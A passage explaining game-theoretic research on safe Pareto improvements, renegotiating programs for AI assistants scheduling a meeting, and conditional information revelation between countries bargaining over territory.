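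Players can also profit by selling a claim that pays out if they fail to coordinate. In a symmetric game of Chicken, mutual daring gives each player −9, while every other outcome has a total payoff of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players sell a security that pays its holder 24 if both dare in the token game. If both do, they choose a better outcome in the real game and hand over the 24 this saves them, so daring is as bad for them as before. If each dares with probability 1/6, the security is worth 24/36, or 2/3, to a buyer, and the players split the price equally. They act like insurers, receiving a fixed sum in advance and paying out if both dare.

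Sauerberg and Oesterheld then searched for safe Pareto improvements in randomly generated two-player games, with 50,000 games for each number of strategies per player from three to nine. Allowing token games with payments between the players made improvements substantially more common and larger than they were under earlier methods. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because the players could use them to shift gains from one to the other.

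All of this assumes that people will play the new game the way they would have played the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this as a formal assumption about games with the same structure and no strictly dominated actions (actions that, like conceding, are always worse than some alternative). The assumption is plausible, but CDT doesn't guarantee it. Chicken has several equilibria, and a player who expects her opponent to swerve in the original game might not expect the equivalent move from him when the moves have new names.

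### Would each side agree?

Two sides can miss out on improvements that would help everybody if each insists on a different one. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their users. One user values the first time slot at 3 and the second at 1, while the other values them at 1 and 3. A third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. Each assistant may insist on its user's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

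One proposal is to use programs that renegotiate. Each program works out the default outcome and, if it is wasteful, looks for a better one that both programs accept. In this case, the programs could fall back on the third slot. Someone who uses such a program loses nothing as long as others don't punish her for being willing to renegotiate.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player has no reason to reject programs that guarantee every player at least the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. In the scheduling example this minimum is 1 each, so the players avoid getting nothing. It is also 1 each in the race, where the efficient splits are 5–5, 9–1 and 1–9. But if people can divide 10 any way they like, giving one person everything is efficient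 too, so the minimum is 0 and the guarantee doesn't help.

The assumptions about beliefs matter a great deal. With a fallback of 1 in the race, committing to 9 is never worse than waiting, so a guarantee might encourage the demands that make it necessary. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a player who offers to settle for such a minimum is certain that the offer won't make others less accommodating. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where they worked, lists this assumption among those that need more research. It adds that their program should be redesigned, because the current version offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

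The Center also discusses a condition under which people might accept an improvement, which is that the agent demands the same as she would have if the other side had refused to take part. Even this may not be enough, because an agent might demand 60 per cent from everyone because she expects most people to take part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if she had known that they wouldn't.

### Revealing a secret on condition

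So far, each side has known what the other stands to gain or lose. When they don't know this, being readable carries another risk, because a person who lets others verify one fact about her may also reveal another that they can use against her.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war. Country A offers to split a territory with country B but doesn't know how strong B's army is. Suppose the territory is worth 10 and a war would lower each country's payoff by 1. B wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so fighting is worth 7 to a strong B and 2 to a weak one. If A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is strong, A's best offer is 2. A weak B accepts, but a strong B goes to war, which gives A an expected payoff of 1 and B an expected payoff of 7.

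A strong B could avoid the war by letting inspectors see its army. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is B's weak point. A won't attack while it has to guess, because it would lose more from a failed attack than it would gain from a successful one. Once it knew the location, it could make a surprise attack that reduced B's payoff by 2. If A then offered B the 7 that B could get by fighting, B would end up with 5, so B prefers to keep its secret and fight.

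Conditional disclosure solves this. B submits a device that reveals B's information only if A's device will give a strong B, say, 7.5 and won't attack the weak point. Both countries prefer this agreement to war, since A gets 2.5 instead of 1 and a strong B gets 7.5 instead of 7.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for devices of this kind. The earlier *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers conditional commitments without disclosure. It allows only agreements under which nobody would gain by pretending to be a different type. This rules out the agreement above, because a weak B would claim to be strong. The new theorem drops the restriction, because a weak B can't make that claim if B has to prove its strength.

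The bargaining problem remains even without the secret, however. Any agreement that gives a strong B between 7 and 9 is at least as good as war for both countries. If B will disclose its strength only to a device that gives it 8.5, and A has committed to giving no more than 7.5, B reveals nothing and they go to war.
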